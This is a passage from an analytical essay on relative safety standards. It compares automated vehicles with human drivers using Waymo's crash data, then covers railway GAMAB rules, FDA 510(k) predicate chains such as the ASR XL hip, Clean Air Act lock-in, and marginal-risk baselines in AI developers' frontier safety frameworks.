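A German government ethics commission, which also reported in 2017, similarly held that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise to cause less harm than human driving. It called this a positive balance of risks, though engineers now usually say "positive risk balance". Like some older railway rules, this test takes existing transport as its baseline. But the commission did not accept every trade-off that lowers total harm. It gave the protection of individuals priority over utilitarian considerations, and said that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who had no part in creating them.

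Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a more demanding comparison. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be, which is a form of positive risk balance. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

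Whether a car passes can depend on whether it is compared with average or careful drivers. Crashes involving a drunk driver account for about 30% of American road deaths. If drunk drivers cover a tiny share of miles, leaving out these crashes lowers the human death rate by about 30%. A car 10% safer than the average driver would then cause about 29% more deaths per mile than sober drivers (0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.29). It would satisfy RAND's permissive policy but fail the British standard.

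Whether a car that is 10% safer than the average human driver saves lives depends on whose driving it replaces. If it takes over the same share of everyone's driving, deaths on those miles fall by 10%. If most of the people who switch to it are sober drivers, and drunk drivers keep driving themselves, deaths rise. Kalra and Groves's comparison with the average driver is safest to rely on when the cars take over risky trips, such as journeys home from bars.

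Careful drivers are harder to measure than average ones because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Regulators can instead check whether an automated system avoids the collisions that a model driver would avoid. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, describes such a driver for situations such as another car cutting in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, so at 60 km/h the car travels about 19 metres before it begins to slow.

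Waymo uses a similar model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watches the conflict. In simulations published in 2022, Waymo's system prevented 75% of a small set of crashes, while the model driver prevented 62.5%. This is some evidence that the system meets a careful-driver standard, but only for the kinds of crashes Waymo simulated.

The European Union's 2022 approval rules turn the baseline into a fixed number, an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on existing crash data. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death per 300 million miles. The limit starts as a relative criterion but works as an absolute one, since it would not loosen if human drivers became more dangerous. UN negotiators drafted a broader regulation on automated driving for adoption in 2026. It relies on a manufacturer's safety case, which is a structured argument that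 the system is free of unreasonable risk.

### Waymo's crash record

Crash records are hard to compare because robotaxi companies have had to report far smaller incidents than human drivers do. Scraping the underside of a car while turning into a parking lot could count as a crash. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all crashes by human drivers, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported.

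Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the description of every incident reported from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. Only 22% of the 736 crashes across all companies met this standard, including the doubtful cases. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its mileage. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, compared with about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles of human driving. The table gives Waymo's rate per mile as a share of the human rate.

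| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Waymo car hits the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another car hits the Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Side-on and angled collisions | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| One vehicle only | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
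| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 2.81 |

Waymo easily meets the standard of a non-inferiority trial overall, because the upper end of the interval is 60% below the human rate. For cyclists, the data are consistent with anything from 62% below the human rate to almost four times the human rate. An evaluator who required evidence for each kind of road user would not have approved Waymo on these data alone.

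Researchers at Waymo reached similar overall conclusions with another method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

On its website, Waymo applies the same general method to its 271.3 million miles. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. There were 15 intersection collisions with injuries, compared with an expected 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions with injuries, with 88 compared to an expected 169.

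Waymo has still not driven enough miles for deaths to be judged separately, as the company acknowledged when it had 170.7 million. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A count of two could arise by chance even if Waymo's true rate were the same.

The federal reports also don't show how many occupants were hurt, because they record only the worst injury in each crash. Airbag data can partly fill this gap. In Waymo's figures, airbags in its own cars deployed about 95% less often per mile than airbags in human-driven cars. Subtracting these crashes from all airbag crashes leaves those in which only someone else's airbag deployed, and their rate was a little more than 50% below the human benchmark. People in other cars have therefore benefited too, but less than people in the Waymo.

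Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample had no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined how empty cars affected injury rates for driverless cars from all companies. Among relatively severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. The figure for occupied driverless cars was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it is not evidence that driverless cars drive better.

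### Changing the human benchmark

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, which it calls the "status quo". This is a reasonable way to estimate what happens when its cars replace typical local driving. Teoh and colleagues make the same comparison but point out that human crash rates include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a crash rate below the human one does not make a system "safe".

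Leaving out drunk drivers would probably not reverse the overall result. To match an 82% reduction, careful drivers would need to have fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as drivers in general. Limiting the comparison to newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, also makes little difference. Waymo cites an insurance claims study, carried out with Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars of all ages and 90% fewer than those from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

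Time and place matter more, because robotaxis often work in busy districts and late at night, when human drivers crash more. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) compared 127 million Waymo miles with human driving in the same places and at the same hours. Matching raised the benchmark human crash rate by 41% to 71%, depending on the type of crash. Against this higher benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes (confidence interval 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%). Without matching, the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 69% to 75%.

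Waymo also raises its injury benchmark to account for the 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without this correction, the reduction on its website would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is sensible, but the 32% is a national estimate and may not fit each city.

Together, these choices can change the benchmark about fivefold. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The lower figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places that Waymo didn't serve at the time. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars, which is 47% below even the lower figure.

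The results for vulnerable road users are less certain. The next table compares the injury crashes reported on Waymo's website with two expected totals, one from Waymo's adjusted benchmark and one from the human rates in the IIHS study. The confidence intervals are rough and treat the expected totals as exact.

| Person involved | Waymo injury crashes | Expected by Waymo | Ratio (95% interval) | Expected at IIHS rates | Ratio (95% interval) |
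|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.16) | 23 | 0.31 (0.12 to 0.63) |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.26) | 14 | 0.66 (0.30 to 1.25) |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.37) | 14 | 0.58 (0.25 to 1.15) |

The IIHS rates make this a hard test for Waymo in most respects, because they leave out unreported crashes and include suburbs where drivers meet few cyclists. They also count some human crashes in which nobody was hurt, which makes the test easier. Pedestrians are clearly safer under both benchmarks. For cyclists and motorcyclists, the improvement is clear only if Waymo's adjustments are broadly right. They probably are, since cyclists are more common in dense districts, but this finding depends on the adjustments much more than the overall result does.

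A local baseline also sets a different standard in each city. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4.63 police-reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.40 in the San Francisco area, so an automated car with 3 would meet the standard in Phoenix but not in San Francisco. Part of the difference comes from Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting crashes, but where roads really are more dangerous, a relative criterion allows automated cars to be more dangerous too. Streetsblog NYC (2026) therefore called the human-driver standard far too low, but accepted that "safer than humans" is better than nothing.

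All these comparisons are per mile, so they don't show the overall effect on a city. A robotaxi with 18% of the human rate of injury crashes could drive five miles for every human mile it replaced and still have fewer injury crashes. Robotaxis can also replace bus or train journeys, so the average human driver isn't always the right comparison. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit.

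### Negligence behind a good average

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, objects to judging these vehicles by totals alone. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and later work with the law professor William Widen, he argues that a fleet could reduce deaths overall while driving negligently in some situations or moving risk onto vulnerable road users. A human driver who runs a red light and hits someone can't escape blame by pointing to years of safe driving. Koopman thinks companies should face the same standard.

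His objection covers the two-group example at the start, in which a lower total hid a doubling of errors in the smaller group. Waymo's data give little support to the idea that its cars have shifted risk onto vulnerable road users as a whole. On Waymo's own benchmark, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists would have been involved in about 20% of injury crashes, but they were involved in about 13% of those that happened. There were also fewer injury crashes involving these groups, 24 compared with an expected 201.

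Risk could instead have moved to drivers behind the robotaxis, for example if the cars brake abruptly. Waymo had almost 50% fewer rear-end injury crashes than expected from its human benchmark. These crashes make up about 48% of its injury crashes, against 17% in the benchmark, because other types fell even more. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about 12% as often as another vehicle hit them from behind, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. If abrupt braking caused some of these collisions, the 12% would exaggerate how well driverless cars avoid hitting others, although Jang saw no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

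Broad categories can still include a group that does worse. Neither Waymo's published totals nor the IIHS comparison reports separate rates for children, wheelchair users or people walking in the dark, so if risk shifted onto one of these groups, it would probably go unnoticed.

Koopman's complaint about negligence is harder to answer with crash rates. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 of its 64 crashes, and possibly in 5 others. They based these judgements on short descriptions written by the company. Jang found that such descriptions can mislead a reader. A language model that classified crashes from the text identified only 7 of the 26 in which the recorded points of contact suggested that the automated car had struck the other vehicle.

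Dangerous driving also doesn't always cause a crash. By early December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo then issued a software recall. No child was hurt, so these incidents don't raise the injury rate. But a human driver who repeatedly passed stopped school buses would face penalties regardless of his crash record, and under the careful-driver standard such behaviour is a failure in itself.

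The lower total still matters despite this objection. The crash data suggest that more people would have been injured if regulators had withdrawn all Waymo cars because of the school buses and human drivers had taken over their trips. Regulators have less drastic options, such as keeping the cars away from bus routes at school times until the company fixes the fault. They can require a good overall record and set rules against particular kinds of dangerous driving.

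Waymo's record also doesn't show that other companies' cars are safe. Teoh and colleagues judged Cruise's cars to be definite or possible main contributors in 9 of 41 driverless crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo. The samples are small, so the difference may be due to chance. Without mileage data, nobody outside the company could compare Cruise's crash rate with that of human drivers.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

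Surveys suggest that many people would reject a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than a human driver. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Some judged whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable from human-driven cars, and others judged the same levels for self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally acceptable. Half of the respondents wanted the risk from self-driving cars to be about a hundredth of the current traffic risk.

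In three studies published in 2021, with 4,566 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found similarly high demands. They traced these demands partly to a general distrust of algorithms and partly to people's tendency to think they drive better than average. People who believe they are much safer than other drivers have little reason to switch to a car that is only somewhat safer than the average driver.

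Whether Waymo meets the demand for a fourfold improvement depends on the measure. Its cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers based on the 82% reduction in injury crashes, but only about 3.1 times as safe based on the 68% reduction in all police-reportable crashes. Neither figure measures deaths. The survey answers of 499 people in China in the late 2010s also may not predict what Americans who have ridden in robotaxis would accept now.

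Even an accurate survey would not settle what risk is justified. If people demand a fivefold improvement because they overrate their own driving, or because of the status quo bias described earlier, a regulator who followed their wishes would allow deaths that cars short of that standard could have prevented. Public opinion still matters in practice, because a backlash could also delay better cars.

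Popularity doesn't justify a risk either. Passengers might accept a robotaxi that protected them well but endangered cyclists, particularly if it was cheap. The passengers can decide whether to ride, but a cyclist can't choose which cars pass her, and their approval doesn't compensate her for any extra risk.

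## Older safety laws that use existing products as the standard

Railway engineers used relative safety criteria long before robotaxis were tested. The best-known, GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), requires a new rail system to present no more risk overall than a comparable system already in service. The European railway standard EN 50126 lists GAMAB among several ways of deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

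French law uses a nearly identical principle called GAME, "globally at least equivalent". STRMTG, the state agency for the safety of metros, trams and similar systems, explains in its guide *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) how builders can show that they meet it under a 2017 decree. An earlier STRMTG guide traces the requirement to a 2003 decree. France has since extended the principle to road transport, and STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) applies it to automated passenger vehicles.

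### What "globally" permits

"Globally" means that evaluators look at total risk. A driverless metro may remove the risk of a driver passing a red signal but add a risk at the doors, so a rule against increasing any hazard would block it. GAMAB lets designers trade one risk for another, even when this lowers the risk for some people and raises it for others. The table shows a made-up case.

| Expected deaths per decade | Old line | New line |
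|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 6 | 3 |
| People at level crossings | 3 | 2 |
| Track workers (200 people) | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

The new line passes, even though each track worker's yearly risk rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 670. Britain's safety regulator treats 1 in 1,000 a year as roughly the most any worker should face, so applying a fixed limit on individual risk would reveal this hidden shift in risk and rule out the design.

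German engineers developed another fixed limit, minimum endogenous mortality. It is based on the lowest natural death rate of any age group, that of children between about 5 and 15. In the railway standard, this rate is 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 per person a year. The limit doesn't depend on how dangerous the existing railway is, but it can go out of date. Children's death rates in much of western Europe have fallen to half the standard's figure or less, so a recalculated limit would be at least twice as strict.

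British law also requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If a £1 million warning system would save one track worker's life, and analysts value preventing a death at £2 million, the railway has to install it. Under GAMAB, the railway could leave it out because the new line is already safer than the old one. One advantage of GAMAB is that nobody has to put a price on a life.

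GAMAB can lock in old risks to a greater or lesser extent, depending on who picks the comparison. Every improvement raises the standard for the next project if regulators use the safest comparable line, but builders who are free to choose may pick an older, more dangerous one. American law lets makers of medical devices choose which existing device theirs is compared with.

### Clearing a device because it resembles another

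Congress gave the FDA broad authority over medical devices in 1976. The highest-risk devices were supposed to need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices take an easier route, called 510(k) after a section of the law. The manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Broadly, the two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety.

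The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with a still older device, and so on back to products on sale before 1976. As *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains, equivalence is evidence only that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If the predicate is dangerous or useless, the new device may be too. Small changes also add up along the chain until the latest device is very different from the first. This "predicate creep" affects a device's design and purpose, whereas the earlier example of software updates concerned measured accuracy.

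The ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, had a metal ball that moved against a metal cup. The FDA record in Innolitics' *K040627* (2005) lists three product lines as predicates (the earlier devices used for comparison) for the first ASR clearance, including DePuy's own Pinnacle metal-on-metal cup. In July 2008 the FDA cleared larger sizes, also by comparison with earlier devices. The entry in Innolitics' *K080991* (2008) reads "No clinical data provided".

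Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the ASR XL's predecessors back through 95 devices and more than five decades in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). The chain ended with three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips. The ASR XL's surface, joint type and head size also each resembled something earlier, but no earlier device had combined all three.

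In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed repeat surgery within five years. That was more than four times the rate for all hip replacements, or roughly 100 extra operations per 1,000 patients. DePuy had withdrawn the device from Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010. FDA began requiring premarket approval for all metal-on-metal total hips in May 2016, forty years after Congress passed the law (*Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*). FDA's *General Information about Hip Implants* lists no approved metal-on-metal total hips on the American market since then.

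A relative test based on patients' results would probably have caught the problem. Ardaugh and colleagues note that the high rate of repeat surgery was visible after nine months in Australian records, which compared the ASR with other conventional hips. The 510(k) review compared designs instead. It also let the manufacturer use any legally marketed device as the baseline, even one that its maker had recalled, unless the FDA had formally removed it or a court had ruled against it.

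As with the hip, the evidence for some surgical meshes was thin. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two dated from before 1976, so the FDA had no public evidence on them, and summaries for six others were missing. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results and included no clinical data.

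### What recalls can and can't show

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) studied 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) route that then had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Researchers identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of these (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. Devices that descended from recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched devices that didn't (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). In a second study, described by MedTech Dive, products citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled.

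These results are consistent with defects passing down the chain, but they don't prove that this happens. A critic quoted by RAPS (2023) points out that a recall may result from a later change to a sound product. Manufacturers often cite their own devices as predicates, so a company with poor quality control could have a recalled predicate and a recalled successor that share no design flaw. Age alone doesn't seem to make a predicate risky. In the second study, devices that cited older predicates were less likely to be recalled, even though the FDA had proposed in 2018 to steer manufacturers towards predicates no more than ten years old.

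Critics of the 510(k) route often cite its share of recalls. Of 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, 80 (71%) involved 510(k) devices, according to a study summarised in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*. That share is weak evidence of the risk of each device, because nearly all devices take this route. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017.

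| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

Allowing for time on the market, devices with full approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices and 7.3 times the rate of Class I recalls. This doesn't show that clinical trials make devices worse, because fully approved devices include pacemakers and other products that can kill when they fail, and they are monitored more closely. But it does mean that raw recall counts can't prove the 510(k) route is more dangerous. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation* reports that most features of 193 high-risk devices with full approval, and of the studies behind them, did not predict recalls. Devices therefore still need monitoring after launch,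 even when the evidence required beforehand is stricter.

Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a problem. A surgeon knows when a hip implant has to come out, but a radiologist who misses a tumour because software gave the image a low score may never find out.

### The ancestors of medical AI

Almost all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States have entered the market through the 510(k) route. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances. Another 21 came through premarket approval, and the remaining 40 used the De Novo route, which is for new types of low-to-moderate-risk device that have no predicate.

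A single De Novo decision can lead to many later clearances. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that alerts stroke teams when a brain scan suggests a blocked artery. The decision created a new product category, in which 27 manufacturers had obtained 85 further clearances by mid-2026. It also set special requirements for the category, and if these were too weak, that could affect all 85 clearances.

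Many AI devices trace their clearance back to devices that contain no AI. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that the devices cleared in 2024 relied on 141 different main predicates, of which only 91 used AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) reports a similar pattern for 2019 to 2021, and found that in radiology the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates. Software that measures a structure and software that diagnoses disease can fail in quite different ways, so a good record for one is weak evidence about the other.

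The chains of predicates also grow quickly. The predicates in Almarie and colleagues' study had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain would gain four or five links in a decade, and creep could occur at each one. Outsiders would have trouble measuring this creep, because only 49 of the 168 public summaries for 2024 gave both sensitivity and specificity, and only 26 gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the test data.

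There is even less evidence that the devices help patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 devices to registered trials, but only three to trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. They relied on FDA summaries and automated searches, which could miss trials that hospitals ran independently. But even if they missed many trials, most devices would still not have been tested on these outcomes.

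Recalls have been uncommon so far. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 AI devices had been recalled, including 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap narrowed when they accounted for other differences between devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily.

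The 510(k) route gets improvements to patients sooner. In 2024 the median AI device took 151 days to clear this way, compared with 372 for De Novo. Requiring a new trial for a modest update to a well-tested product could delay a real benefit. That argument is much weaker when nobody has tested the first product in the chain of comparisons.

### How strict rules for new plants kept old ones running

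Lock-in can also happen when newcomers face stricter rules. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new American power plants and factories to meet federal emission standards, while existing ones faced mostly looser state rules. Amendments in 1977 added a demanding permit process. By the end of that decade, new coal plants generally needed scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from the smoke. An old plant faced the stricter rules only if its owner modified it in a way that significantly raised emissions, and routine maintenance didn't count as modification.

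The rules made replacing an old plant more expensive but left the cost of keeping it unchanged, so owners had a reason to keep repairing plants that legislators had expected to wear out and close. Suppose an old plant emits 100 units of pollution a year, and its owner would replace it today with one that emits 30. A strict standard would require the new plant to emit only 10, but the added cost would make the owner wait. Over 30 years, replacing the old plant now with the 30-unit plant produces 900 units. Waiting d years for the 10-unit plant produces 100d + 10(30 − d), which exceeds 900 if the delay is longer than about six years and eight months.

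Economists have found such delays. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue (1993) studied 44 electric utilities from 1969 to 1983 and estimated that the unequal rules raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by about three years. They found no significant increase in emissions as a result. John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone (2004) studied factories in New York State and found that the permit process discouraged owners from modifying old plants and did little to hasten the plants' closure.

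The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that generating units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010, but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. Per unit of electricity, they emitted about 3.6 times as much as newer ones. The law can't explain all of this, since a coal plant that has paid off its debts is cheap to run under almost any rules. The case that the law locked in old plants is therefore strong, but the case that it increased total pollution is weaker.

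Regulators can avoid the problem by covering old plants too. In 1990 Congress capped total sulphur dioxide from power plants and let owners trade permits to emit it. An old plant's emissions then had a price, which gave its owner a reason to clean it up or run it less.

### Huber's case against judging new risks more harshly

Peter Huber, a lawyer and engineer, argued in *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* (1983) that much of American safety law treats new products more strictly than existing ones. A regulator usually has to prove that an existing product is too dangerous before removing it, while a manufacturer has to prove that a new product is safe before introducing it. When the evidence is unclear, the old product therefore remains on the market and the new one is kept off, even if the new one is probably safer.

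Politics favours this arrangement because workers and customers who depend on an existing product will fight to keep it, while people whom a blocked product would have saved don't know who they are. Huber thought newer technology tends to be safer than what it replaces, so obstructing it can raise total risk. He wanted regulators to consider which older risks a new product would displace. His argument is a serious objection to requiring an AI system to be far better than the people or software it would replace.

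The argument works best when the new product replaces an old one. If people use a new tool in addition to what they already use, its risk is added to the existing risk. Newer products are also not always safer. The ASR XL was much worse than the ordinary hip implants that patients would otherwise have received. A higher standard for new products can also be reasonable when a safeguard is cheap to build in at the start but expensive to add later. Where the double standard causes harm, regulators can tighten the rules for the old product instead of relaxing those for the new one.

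### "Unsafe at any AUC"

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, July 2026) draws a different lesson from the history of safety regulation. Its title comes from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about the American car industry. AUC, a common score for classifiers, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

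Carmakers in the 1960s blamed crashes on drivers and roads. Nader drew attention to the "second collision", when occupants hit the inside of the car, because manufacturers could do something about it. Kroll and colleagues think that AI developers similarly focus on what they can score, such as accuracy or resistance to misuse. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system of software, people, organisations and incentives, and that a component can meet its specification while the system does harm.

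Two examples bear on relative criteria. When Boeing added a subsystem to the 737 MAX 8, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. The MAX version had important differences that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed. Boeing's argument used the reasoning of substantial equivalence, and it failed because the baseline came from a different setting. The second example is a health-care algorithm that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A replacement that predicted costs more accurately would have scored better and could have left the bias in place.

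Better performance can even increase harm, as when more accurate recognition makes it easier for a government to track its critics. These cases show that a higher score is not enough to prove a system safe. Kroll and colleagues selected well-known disasters and did not compare them with similar projects that went well, so we can't infer from these cases how often better scores fail to improve safety.

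Kroll and colleagues' definition of safety is harder to use. They consider any system that causes harm unsafe, however well it performs. By that standard human drivers, robotaxis and double-read mammograms are all unsafe, so the definition doesn't help a regulator choose between alternatives. They separate safety, which aims to eliminate defined losses, from risk management, which weighs those losses against other goals. But a hospital deciding whether to replace one imperfect process with another has to weigh losses. Their argument is a better reason to compare whole systems in use, including the staff who must catch the software's mistakes, than to stop comparing.

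The history of Nader's book supports both sides. Its first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, and he said early models were prone to loss of control. In 1972 a federal study concluded that the car handled at least as well as some of its contemporaries. The Corvair had passed a relative test, but Nader's wider complaint was that those other cars were dangerous too. In 1966 about 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, more than four times the rate of recent years.

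From 1968, federal standards required new cars to have seat belts and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Old cars were exempt, which is the double standard Huber criticised. But the equipment added little to the price of a car, and drivers kept replacing their old ones. Better roads, tougher enforcement against drunk driving and better emergency care also helped reduce deaths.

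## AI developers' rules on marginal risk

AI developers write most of the safety rules for their own models. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a frontier safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. GovAI found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly measured marginal risk against competitors' models. These companies could therefore relax their safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI finds it hard to imagine a regulator accepting that argument from an aviation company whose competitor had caused more deaths.

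### Baselines with and without AI

A developer that reports marginal risk has to decide whether the baseline includes other AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes the two options. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose a new model would help a novice carry out a cyberattack, but anyone can already download a model that offers the same help. The new model adds a lot of risk relative to the pre-AI baseline and almost none relative to the post-AI one.

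The post-AI baseline helps a company decide whether to release a model, because it shows what the release would change. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so withholding an equivalent one may protect few people. The baseline's weakness is that it can rise with every release. In the table below, total risk starts at 100 in 2023, and each release may add up to 5% to the existing risk.

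| Release | Total risk afterwards | Increase over the previous level | Increase over 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105 | 5% (passes) | 5% (passes) |
| 2nd | 110 | 5% (passes) | 10% (fails) |
| 5th | 128 | 5% (passes) | 28% (fails) |
| 10th | 163 | 5% (passes) | 63% (fails) |

After ten releases, risk is 63% higher, although every release passed the post-AI test. Risk from medical software can also rise gradually as each update replaces the last, but old AI models may stay in use, and several companies add to the total. Five companies with two releases each could produce the same 63% increase within a year. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

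A developer can also pass by taking smaller steps. A model that would add 20% fails a 5% limit, but four releases that each add 4.7% all pass and together have the same effect. A yearly limit that all developers share would close this loophole.

A pre-AI baseline stops the compounding but doesn't limit the total risk. If ten developers each release a model that alone would raise risk from 100 to 105, and the added risks don't overlap, the total reaches 150. The workshop paper found that companies were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. It recommends that they make their baseline clear, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

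According to GovAI, the industry body Frontier Model Forum warns in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggests that common industry practices may help. GovAI adds that it is still unclear what those practices should be. The Forum also considers safety frameworks especially valuable for dangers where a model adds "heightened marginal risk" rather than just replacing equally effective tools. This focuses effort on the dangers that AI changes most, but a serious danger that existing tools already pose may get less attention.

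### What the companies' clauses allow

Companies revise their frameworks often. The table summarises the clauses of five companies as GovAI found them in October 2025.

| Company and date | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can affect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's highly capable model that lacks comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires for that capability |
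| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | The recommended level of security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | Whether the model reaches the "critical" threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model reaches a threshold |

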